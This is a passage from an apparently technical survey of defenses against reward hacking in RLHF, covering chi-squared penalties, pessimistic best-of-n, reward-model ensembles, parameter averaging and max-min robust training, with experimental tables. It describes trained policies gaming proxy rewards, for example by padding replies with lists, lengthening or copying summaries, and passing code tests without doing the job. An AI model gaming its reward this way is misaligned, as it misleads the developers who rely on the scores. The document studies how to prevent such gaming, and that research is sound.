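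| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the pandemic and insulin settings, though, penalties on actions left the policy performing about as well as it had at the start, and only penalties on occupancy produced a real gain. Outside the gridworld, switching from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared divergence. When the penalty compared only the states a policy visits, and not its actions, chi-squared divergence did worse than KL in the traffic and pandemic settings.

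These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A developer could not do that, and the margin for error is small. In traffic, the true reward fell from −1.33 to −45.7 when the KL penalty on actions was 2.5 times lighter than the best one, and from −1.15 to −54.4 when the chi-squared penalty on occupancy was four times lighter.

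For the language model, GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained policies with the reference policy. The chi-squared policies won 52.8% of comparisons in the median run, with a range of 52.0% to 54.0%. The KL policies won 51.5% in the median run, but one of the five won only 11.9%. The chi-squared penalty therefore improved typical quality only slightly over KL, and its main benefit was that no run failed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the method's worst-case guarantee weak and train against the worst reward function with the given correlation to the proxy.

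### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Direct preference training can use the same idea. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of DPO. Where DPO computes a response's implicit reward as $\beta\log z$, with $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, *chi-squared preference optimisation* uses

$$\beta\,(z+\log z).$$

The term $z$ comes from a chi-squared penalty and $\log z$ from a KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, as it did with outputs a and b, and the reward then cannot be recovered from the policy. The logarithm keeps the probability above zero.

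The new term sharply limits how much training can raise a rare response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, DPO can multiply that probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while chi-squared preference optimisation can multiply it by roughly 11.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy that the developer would like to match. For a target policy $\pi^*$, define its coverage coefficient as

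$$C=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $n$ comparisons between the reference policy's responses, the trained policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that has probability 10% under the reference policy, $C$ is 10. If that probability is 1%, $C$ is 100, and the developer needs ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could have produced, so a single badly covered policy is enough to make the guarantee weak.

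The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the family of policies is well-specified. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on $C$, which is unknown. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with coverage of the target policy alone.

One of their examples compares DPO with chi-squared preference optimisation. Suppose the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and all other responses are worth 0. About 14% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons contain neither rare response, so the fitted rewards for the two may be swapped. In that case, with $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.02. Chi-squared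 preference optimisation gives it 0.5% of the time and averages 0.497. A heavier penalty helps DPO only partly, because it also makes the worthless common responses more likely, and DPO's average never exceeds about 0.47.

Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | Chi-squared win rate |
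|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods performed about equally at the usual settings (first row). The new method did better when training went on too long or the penalty was too light. This is partly because the same $\beta$ imposes a heavier penalty in the new method, which kept the policy much closer to the reference policy. The new method is therefore less sensitive to bad settings, but these results give no evidence that it improves a well-tuned policy. It also did not eliminate the decline (third row).

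### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Best-of-n has no penalty except the choice of $n$. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called inference-time pessimism, which selects among the $n$ responses less greedily. It aims at the policy that maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac\beta2\chi^2$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a constant $\nu$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

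$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta}\right).$$

The algorithm estimates $\nu$ from the samples and accepts each response with a probability proportional to the last factor. For scores between 0 and 1, that factor is at most $1+1/\beta$. When $n=10{,}000$, best-of-n almost always returns the worthless response that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a perfect score. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is at most 11, so inference-time pessimism returns that response at most 1.1% of the time, however many samples it draws.

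More samples bring the algorithm closer to its target policy, so they do not eventually make it worse. Its guarantee holds if the reward model has a small average squared error on the reference policy's responses and the target policy has a small $C$. Best-of-n can match it only under a stricter condition, which limits the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as well as the average ratio, $C$. The largest ratio can be much higher than $C$. For example, if the target policy gives a response 0.1% of the time that the reference policy gives one time in a million, and the two policies otherwise behave alike, the largest ratio is 1,000 but $C$ is only about 2.

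### Training without a penalty

Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL term. DAPO, a recipe for training mathematical reasoning that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, omits it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The reward in such training usually comes from a rule, such as a comparison with the known answer. Unlike a learned reward model, such a rule does not become unreliable when the model's reasoning is unfamiliar. Without the penalty, the developer also does not have to run the reference policy alongside the new one.

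A penalty limits improvement most when the reference policy rarely produces good outputs. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a solution earns a reward of 1, the KL-penalised policy reaches 90% success only if $\beta$ is below about 0.11. Under the chi-squared penalty of inference-time pessimism, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.001. The chi-squared penalty discourages a rare solution as much as an equally rare exploit, so it suits cases where a high score on an unusual output is more likely to reflect an error in the proxy reward than real quality.

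Results from image models suggest that a strong KL penalty can reduce the gains from training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator to draw one to nine objects on request, then tested it on ten. The original model drew ten correctly 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a KL weight of 0.04, 27% with a weight of 0.01 and 28% with no penalty.

Dropping the penalty is reasonable when the reward rule captures nearly everything the developer wants, as it does for a sum with one right answer. It is riskier for code, where METR found that passing the automatic tests often falls short of what maintainers want. A policy can find many ways to pass the tests without doing the job, and training without a penalty does nothing to discourage them. Some researchers also drop the penalty when they use a learned reward model. Wang and colleagues do so because they alter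 the reward signal instead, and they use KL divergence only to measure how far the policy has drifted.

### Penalising only doubtful outputs

GARDO, by He and colleagues, is a compromise for image generation, where the proxy is often unreliable but a constant penalty slows learning. It applies the KL penalty only to images with suspicious scores, about 10% of each batch. These are the images that the proxy ranks much higher within the batch than two other reward models do. GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current one from time to time, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go in total. Finally, it gives good images more weight if they differ from the others for the same prompt.

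The researchers trained one set of models to render text legibly and another to follow instructions about objects, colours and positions. They measured the general quality of the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that they had not used in training.

| Training | Text score | Quality | Instruction score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
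| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty, moving reference | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with extra weight for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty kept nearly all of the gain in the proxy and avoided more than half of the loss in quality, but the ordinary KL penalty produced the best images on both tasks. The choice between them depends on how much the developer values the trained skill relative to everything the proxy doesn't measure. He and colleagues also report good results on the two reward models that decide which images to penalise, but these results are weak evidence of quality because training already steers the policy away from images those models score poorly. An image that all three models wrongly score highly receives no penalty.

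## Reward model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

GARDO penalises an image when two other reward models rank it much lower than the proxy does. A developer can also use such comparisons to change the score itself. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same preferences. Its members tend to give similar scores to ordinary responses, but their scores may differ on unfamiliar ones, where the data do not determine the score. When the scores differ, at least one must be wrong, so a high average is less reliable.

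### Rules for combining scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to turn the scores $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_k$ of $k$ models into one.

- *Mean*: $\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i\hat r_i$.
- *Minimum*: $\min_i\hat r_i$, the lowest score any model gives.
- *Variance penalty*: $\bar r-\lambda s^2$, where $s^2=\frac1k\sum_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets its price.

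Each rule can favour a different response. In this example $\lambda=0.25$, and bold marks each rule's choice.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | **7.00** | 3 | 5.00 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | **6** | 6.00 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.67 | 5 | **6.28** |

When the scores are averaged, two high scores for A outweigh a low one that may be correct. The minimum uses only the lowest score. The variance penalty selects C for any $\lambda$ between about 0.05 and 0.43, and B above that.

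The minimum and the variance penalty work only if the models share a zero point, which preference comparisons do not determine. If model 3 scored every response 10 points lower, the mean would still select A, but the minimum would select whichever response model 3 scored highest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

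Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

$$-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-\hat r_i/\beta}\Big)\;\approx\;\bar r-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The left side approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is small. The right side is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, and the two sides are equal if the scores are normally distributed. With $\beta=2$, the left side gives A, B and C scores of 5.01, 6.00 and 6.27, almost the same as the last column of the table. With $\beta=0.5$, the left side gives A a score of 3.55, but the variance penalty gives −1, even though no model scored A below 3.

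Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the weight of the policy's KL penalty so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$. They acknowledge that the two quantities do different jobs and need not be equal. From another starting point, they derive a formula in which uncertainty raises the score instead of lowering it. Pessimism is therefore justified because optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high, not by uncertainty alone. The penalty on any single response is also imprecise, because a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a typical error of about 71%.

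### Errors that the models share

Suppose each model's error has variance $v$ and any two models' errors have correlation $c$. The sum of $k$ errors has variance $kv+k(k-1)cv$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$v\Big(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\Big).$$

With independent errors, five models leave 20% of the variance. With $c=0.5$, five models leave 60%, ten leave 55%, and adding more never brings it below 50%. For equally good responses with normally distributed errors, the optimism gap is proportional to the standard deviation, so with $c=0.5$ five models reduce the gap by only 23%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%.

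Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. But they measured the errors against another learned model's scores. Noise in those scores looks like an error that all four panel members share, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

If $k$ reward models have the same average error, and their errors have variance $v$ and pairwise correlation $c$, the expected variance among their scores is $v(1-c)(k-1)/k$. Higher correlation lowers this disagreement but makes the models' average score less reliable. With five models and $v=1$, independent errors give an expected disagreement of 0.8, and the error of the average score has variance 0.2. When $c=0.9$, the expected disagreement falls to 0.08 and the variance of the average's error rises to 0.92.

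If we add a response D to the table and all three models give it 8, every rule selects D, whether its true reward is 8 or 1. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that the scores stay the same if we add any amount to a response's true reward and subtract it from every model's error. Detecting an error that all the models share therefore requires evidence of quality other than their scores.

### The first experiments

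*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five proxies, typically with 44 million parameters each. The proxies learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

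With best-of-n up to $n=12{,}500$, all three rules improved the final gold reward over a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum of the proxy rewards or penalising their variance reduced it, but eliminated it only in combination with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With clean labels, disagreement among the proxies almost tripled when the policy maximised their mean, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. The policy maximising the mean had evidently been exploiting errors that only some proxies made. Four proxies worked about as well as five, and noticeably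 better than three.

Randomly flipped labels suit ensembles because each reward model can fit the noise differently. Human preferences also include systematic tendencies, which every model can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries and of assistant replies. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

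The reward models' scores differed much more for the winners of a search. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above a random summary. The gap was 1.96 points when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. About 0.25 points of the apparent gain were therefore specific to the fine-tuning run and another 0.28 to the pretraining run. The remaining 1.68 points could include both real improvement and errors common to all the models.

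Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members shared it. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the reference policy 90.0% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The ensembles' scores were averaged across members. Using the minimum instead lowered the 90.0% to 88.3%, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it in other settings, so varying the pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule.

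The next table gives the larger model's average score for summaries after reinforcement learning with the lightest KL penalty. The ensembles again used the mean.

| Parameters per reward model | Single model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, a heavier KL penalty gave better scores in all three setups, so even the most varied ensemble did not prevent overoptimisation. At 770 million parameters, reducing the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01 improved results for the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, but worsened them for the other two setups. The larger model used for scoring had learned from the same human data as the ensembles, and a separate judge, PaLM 2, found more overoptimisation than that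 model did.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for tricks that earned a higher score from every ensemble member. About 8% of the assistant replies in the training data were lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected replies. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is harder to contradict. Policies trained against individual members changed in the same ways.

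### Averaging the models' parameters

An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' parameters into a single model. This works because all the models start from the same pretrained network and fine-tuning moves them only a short way from it. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The fine-tuning runs differ in their training settings, the order of the data and, in one variant, the starting checkpoint.

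In a simplified two-layer model, averaging the parameters of many runs gives a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose each run learns to use a certain feature of the text with probability $p$. A run that uses the feature must detect it in the first layer and give it weight in the second. Averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$. Averaging the parameters averages each layer separately, so the weight is proportional to $p^2$. A feature that only a fifth of the runs learn therefore keeps 20% of its weight under score averaging and 4% under parameter averaging.

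This should suppress the peculiarities of individual runs, such as memorised labelling mistakes. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, then combined two runs in both ways and compared the results. The model with averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies. But a feature that every run learns has $p=1$ and keeps its full weight, so averaging parameters preserves any error that all the runs share, such as rewarding length.

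In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with an averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the larger language model that had supplied the preference labels. Averaging more models delayed the decline in quality, but ten gave no higher peak than six, possibly because the extra four were less accurate. Ramé and colleagues tested ordinary score averaging with only two models, so the experiment does not show how a larger ensemble would compare. Their method requires shared pretraining, so it cannot use the variety in pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

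### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Another way to save computation is to share most of the network and train several small output layers, or heads, on top of it. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads led to about the same gold reward as three separate models. But heads that use the same features can share the errors in those features. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small set of trainable parameters throughout the network, allow more variation between ensemble members. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

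A single head can also supply an uncertainty estimate. Let $z$ be the list of features that the network computes for a response, and let the score be a weighted sum of them. A Bayesian treatment of the weights gives the score an approximate standard deviation of

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=aI+\sum(z_w-z_l)(z_w-z_l)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $a$ reflects how small the weights were expected to be beforehand. Suppose $a=1$ and the features vary independently. If one feature differed by 1 unit in each of 100 comparisons, each unit of it adds about 0.1 to the uncertainty when it appears alone. A feature that never differed adds 1 per unit. The estimate therefore rises for responses with unfamiliar features, but stays low for an error that the data support.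 If annotators consistently preferred longer answers, the model would be confident that length is good.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score varies. The reward models were based on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the network fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison used a standard benchmark of responses, not responses optimised against the reward models.

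*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one model to predict several quantiles of the reward. The median is the score, and the width of the predicted interval is the uncertainty estimate. But for a response unlike any in the training data, the width is also an extrapolation and can be as wrong as the score.

### Disagreement as a predictor of error

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal errors only if they disagree more about responses they score wrongly. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from another reward model, which gave them the correct probability of every preference. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. Choosing the comparisons with the most disagreement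 for human labelling also worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They measured the correlation on ordinary summaries, not on summaries from a policy optimised for high scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues had their reward models rank a policy's summaries at intervals during reinforcement learning, and found that the models disagreed more as training went on. Disagreement was greatest with a light KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. This shows that disagreement can signal that a policy's responses have become unlike the reward models' training data, but not that it identifies which of those responses are bad. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) correlates ensemble disagreement with a measure of reward hacking over the course of training. Two quantities that both rise during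 training can correlate strongly even if disagreement cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones at a given point in training.

Disagreement between the models did not reveal errors such as the lists and overlong summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from the borderline cases, towards responses that all the models may overrate for the same reason.

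Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining scores on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Five reward models scored 32 solutions from a 360-million-parameter language model that solved 3% of problems per attempt. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, while the minimum score and an uncertainty penalty each gave one 10.8% of the time. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing a correct solution whenever one was available would have reached 36.7%. Compared with the average result from a single model, using the mean of all five scores clearly reduced the inflation of the winning score, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

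## Training against the worst plausible reward

Scoring each response by the lowest score in an ensemble guards against the errors of a handful of reward models. Robust optimisation extends the idea to every reward function in a stated set $\mathcal R$. It treats training as a game. The developer picks a policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function in the set under which that policy does worst, and the developer looks for the policy with the best result:

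$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_\pi[R].$$

If the set of plausible rewards contains the true reward, the policy earns at least its worst-case value over that set. In *distributionally robust optimisation*, the adversary instead picks a probability distribution, such as the distribution of tomorrow's costs, from an *ambiguity set* around an estimate.

### Worst cases that reduce to penalties

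Solving a game is usually harder than solving a maximisation problem, but the adversary's best move often has a simple formula. Suppose a decision had costs $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on $n$ past days. The adversary may give some days more weight than others, as long as the chi-squared divergence from equal weights is at most $\delta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the highest average cost the adversary can reach is

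$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\delta}\,s,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the ordinary average and $s$ the standard deviation of the costs. The adversary gets there by shifting weight towards the expensive days in proportion to how far they exceed the average. (The formula holds while no day's weight would become negative.) If the costs were 1, 2, 3 and 6 and $\delta=0.1$, the average is 3 and the worst case about 3.6. A robust planner would therefore prefer a decision that costs 3.4 every day. Planning for the worst distribution here amounts to charging for variability.

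Costa and Iyengar (2022), in *Distributionally Robust End-to-End Portfolio Construction*, built such a game into end-to-end training. A linear model predicts each stock's return for the coming week, and an optimiser then chooses the portfolio $z$ that solves

$$\min_z\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P(\delta)}\; f(z,p)-\gamma\,\hat y^\top z.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the list of predicted returns, $\gamma$ sets how much the investor values return, and $f(z,p)$ is the variance of the portfolio's past prediction errors when the adversary gives them weights $p$. The adversary can make the forecasts look less reliable than they were, but cannot change the forecasts. Costa and Iyengar use convex duality to rewrite the inner maximisation as a minimisation over a few extra variables. This leaves a single minimisation problem with $\delta$ as a parameter, so training can adjust $\delta$ along with $\gamma$ and the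 forecasting model.

Costa and Iyengar tested the system on weekly returns of 20 large American companies. They first trained it on data from 2000 to January 2013, then ran it until October 2021, retraining it about every two years. Training aimed mainly at a high Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, over the following 13 weeks. The robust system had a higher Sharpe ratio than the same system without the adversary, and both did better on average than forecasting first or putting equal amounts in every stock. With only 20 stocks and a single test period, luck could easily explain these results. Because the returns of every stock are on record, $\delta$, the size of the set, can be chosen in training according to how well the portfolios perform. A developer optimising against a reward model can't choose it this way, because they have no such record of the true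 rewards.

Conversely, Derman and colleagues proved that some familiar penalties in reinforcement learning, including one that favours varied behaviour, are equivalent to training against an adversary who alters the rewards, a result cited by Liu and colleagues. Such proofs usually let the adversary change the reward in each situation independently. Liu and colleagues require the rewards to be correlated with the proxy, which ties the changes together, so the older results do not apply and the game against the adversary needs its own solution.

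### Every reward with a given correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a known correlation $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy, and derive a penalty from one bound. Liu and colleagues include every reward function with that correlation in the set and solve the adversary's problem exactly. They use Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same answer.

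Rescale the proxy $\hat R$ and every candidate reward $R$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. This does not change which policy is best. Each candidate then has the form

$$R=r\hat R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ is the part of the reward that the proxy misses. Under the reference policy it has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $\hat R$. The adversary is free to choose $U$ within those limits.

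Let $L=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which the policy changes each output's probability, and let $a=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]$ be its gain in proxy reward. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]=r\,a+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[L\,U].$$

Since $U$ has mean 0 and no correlation with the proxy, we can subtract $1+a\hat R$ from $L$ without changing the last term. What remains, $L-1-a\hat R$, has variance $\chi^2-a^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last expectation cannot be lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}$. The adversary reaches that value by making $U$ proportional to $-(L-1-a\hat R)$, which gives low rewards to outputs that the policy has made more common than a straight-line response to the proxy would. The guaranteed change in true reward is therefore

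$$r\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]^2}.$$

For a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 2, the guaranteed change in true reward is $0.5-0.87=-0.37$ standard deviations when $r=0.5$ and $0.8-0.6=+0.20$ when $r=0.8$. At $r=0.5$ the policy could still be better than the reference policy, but the correlation cannot rule out a loss of 0.37 standard deviations. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gives −0.45 and +0.19 for the same policy. No valid guarantee can be higher than −0.37 and +0.20, because some reward in the set attains each value.

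The second term vanishes if the policy multiplies each output's probability by $1+a\hat R$. A model that writes single responses can always do this for a small enough $a$, so it can guarantee some gain whenever the correlation is positive. In the five-output example, using the largest possible $a$ with proxy A raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.65. This is the max-min policy for every assumed $r$ up to about 0.91. If the developer assumes the actual correlation of 0.93, the max-min policy earns 0.76, slightly more than the 0.75 from the earlier penalty. It earns 0.71 if the developer assumes 0.99, and 0.10 if the developer trusts the proxy completely. In this example, too much caution loses far less true reward than complete trust does.

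The formula also needs the condition that a robust policy avoids every output the reference policy never produces. A correlation under the reference policy does not constrain the reward for these outputs, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad. In large environments, the policy's only signal to avoid them is an estimate of $L$ from a trained network. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained in earlier experiments, so the policies still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached.

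### Average and worst-case results

Liu and colleagues used the same five settings as Laidlaw and colleagues but ran their own reference policies, so their figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones. In each cell below, the first number is the true reward. The second is the worst case over the set, in standard deviations of reward relative to the reference policy. Higher is better for both.

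| Setting | Reference policy | Earlier penalty | Same, better-trained network | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 / 0 | −666 / −19,600 | −799 / −13,500 | −750 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 / 0 | −12.84 / −5.3 million | −11.06 / −4.5 million | −11.01 / −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 / 0 | −49.7 / −27.5 | −48.3 / −8.8 | −48.2 / −1.7 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 / 0 | 9.10 / −1.5 | 7.96 / −1.1 | 8.24 / −1.4 |
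| Language model | 15.97 / 0 | 16.51 / −1.8 | – | 16.32 / −0.1 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than the original penalty in all five settings, often by a very large margin, but a higher true reward in only two. In the pandemic and insulin settings, training the network for longer was enough for the original penalty to match max-min training. In the language-model setting, an ensemble of reward models reached a true reward of 16.12, lower than either method's.

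The zeros in the reference column follow from the formula, because the reference policy has $a=0$ and $\chi^2=0$. Every trained policy in the table has a negative worst case, so none is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. The max-min policies also do not maximise their own objective, since the reference policy scores higher, at 0. The theorem describes the solution to the game, which training did not find in these environments.

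A less extreme test is to draw rewards from the set at random instead of taking the worst. Liu and colleagues did this in the traffic and pandemic settings, with 1,000 rewards at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This is better evidence of practical robustness than the worst-case results, some of which involve rewards that nobody would want.

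### Choosing the set

One way to exclude absurd rewards is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. For traffic, Liu and colleagues used the proxy's features, which are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This smaller set of rewards gave the first positive guarantees, +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic setting. But neither set contained the true reward, which depends on journey time instead of speed in traffic and includes a political cost that the proxy leaves out in the pandemic setting. When the researchers used the features of the true reward instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The policies still did well, with true rewards of −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic setting.

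The adversary's weights can also help a designer find weak points in a proxy. In the traffic task, with the proxy's features, the adversary put most weight on the distance between cars for three of the four trained policies. For the fourth, trained with the original penalty, it put slightly more weight on speed than on distance. A designer might therefore check the distance and speed parts of the reward first.

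The size of the general set also depends on $r$, which someone has to choose. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in every setting except the language model. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. In traffic, only $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$ gave an improvement. Setting $r$ too high makes the policy rely too much on the proxy, but low values, which in theory should make it more cautious, often failed as well. With $r=0.3$ in the pandemic setting, true reward fell from −12.0 to −19.3. Poor estimates of $L$ or incomplete training probably caused such failures, since a policy that stayed near the reference policy could not have lost so much.

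The researchers chose among these values by comparing the policies' worst-case scores, without looking at the true reward. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, this rule selected the policy with the best or second-best true reward of the nine. The result is promising for developers who cannot see the true reward, though it comes from three simulations. In the gridworld, the chosen value, 0.4, gave the highest true reward but not the best worst-case score.

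A developer who can get some true ratings can estimate $r$ directly. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for $r$ and using its lower end. With 50 rated outputs and a measured correlation of 0.93, the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.96. Using 0.88 with proxy A would produce the safe policy, which is worth 0.65. This method doesn't help if the sample misses the harmful outputs, because the interval will be very narrow and close to 1.

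### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

A policy can have a low worst-case value because some plausible rewards are low for every policy. Wang and colleagues therefore have the adversary maximise regret, the gap in value between the policy and the best policy under the same reward. A reward that is equally low for every policy creates no regret, so the developer does not have to guard against it.

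The ambiguity set contains all distributions of rewards within a given *Wasserstein distance* of the reward model's scores. This distance measures how far rewards have to change, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Only average rewards affect a policy's expected value, so the set reduces to requiring that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the scores of all possible responses add up to at most $\delta$.

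With scores $\hat r_i$ and probabilities $\pi_i$, the two worst cases are

$$\text{value: }\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,\qquad
\text{regret: }\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The adversary lowers the value by subtracting all of $\delta$ from the score of the policy's most frequent response, and raises the regret by adding $\delta$ to the score of a high-scoring response that the policy gives too rarely. Suppose responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=3$.

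| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Reward if the scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
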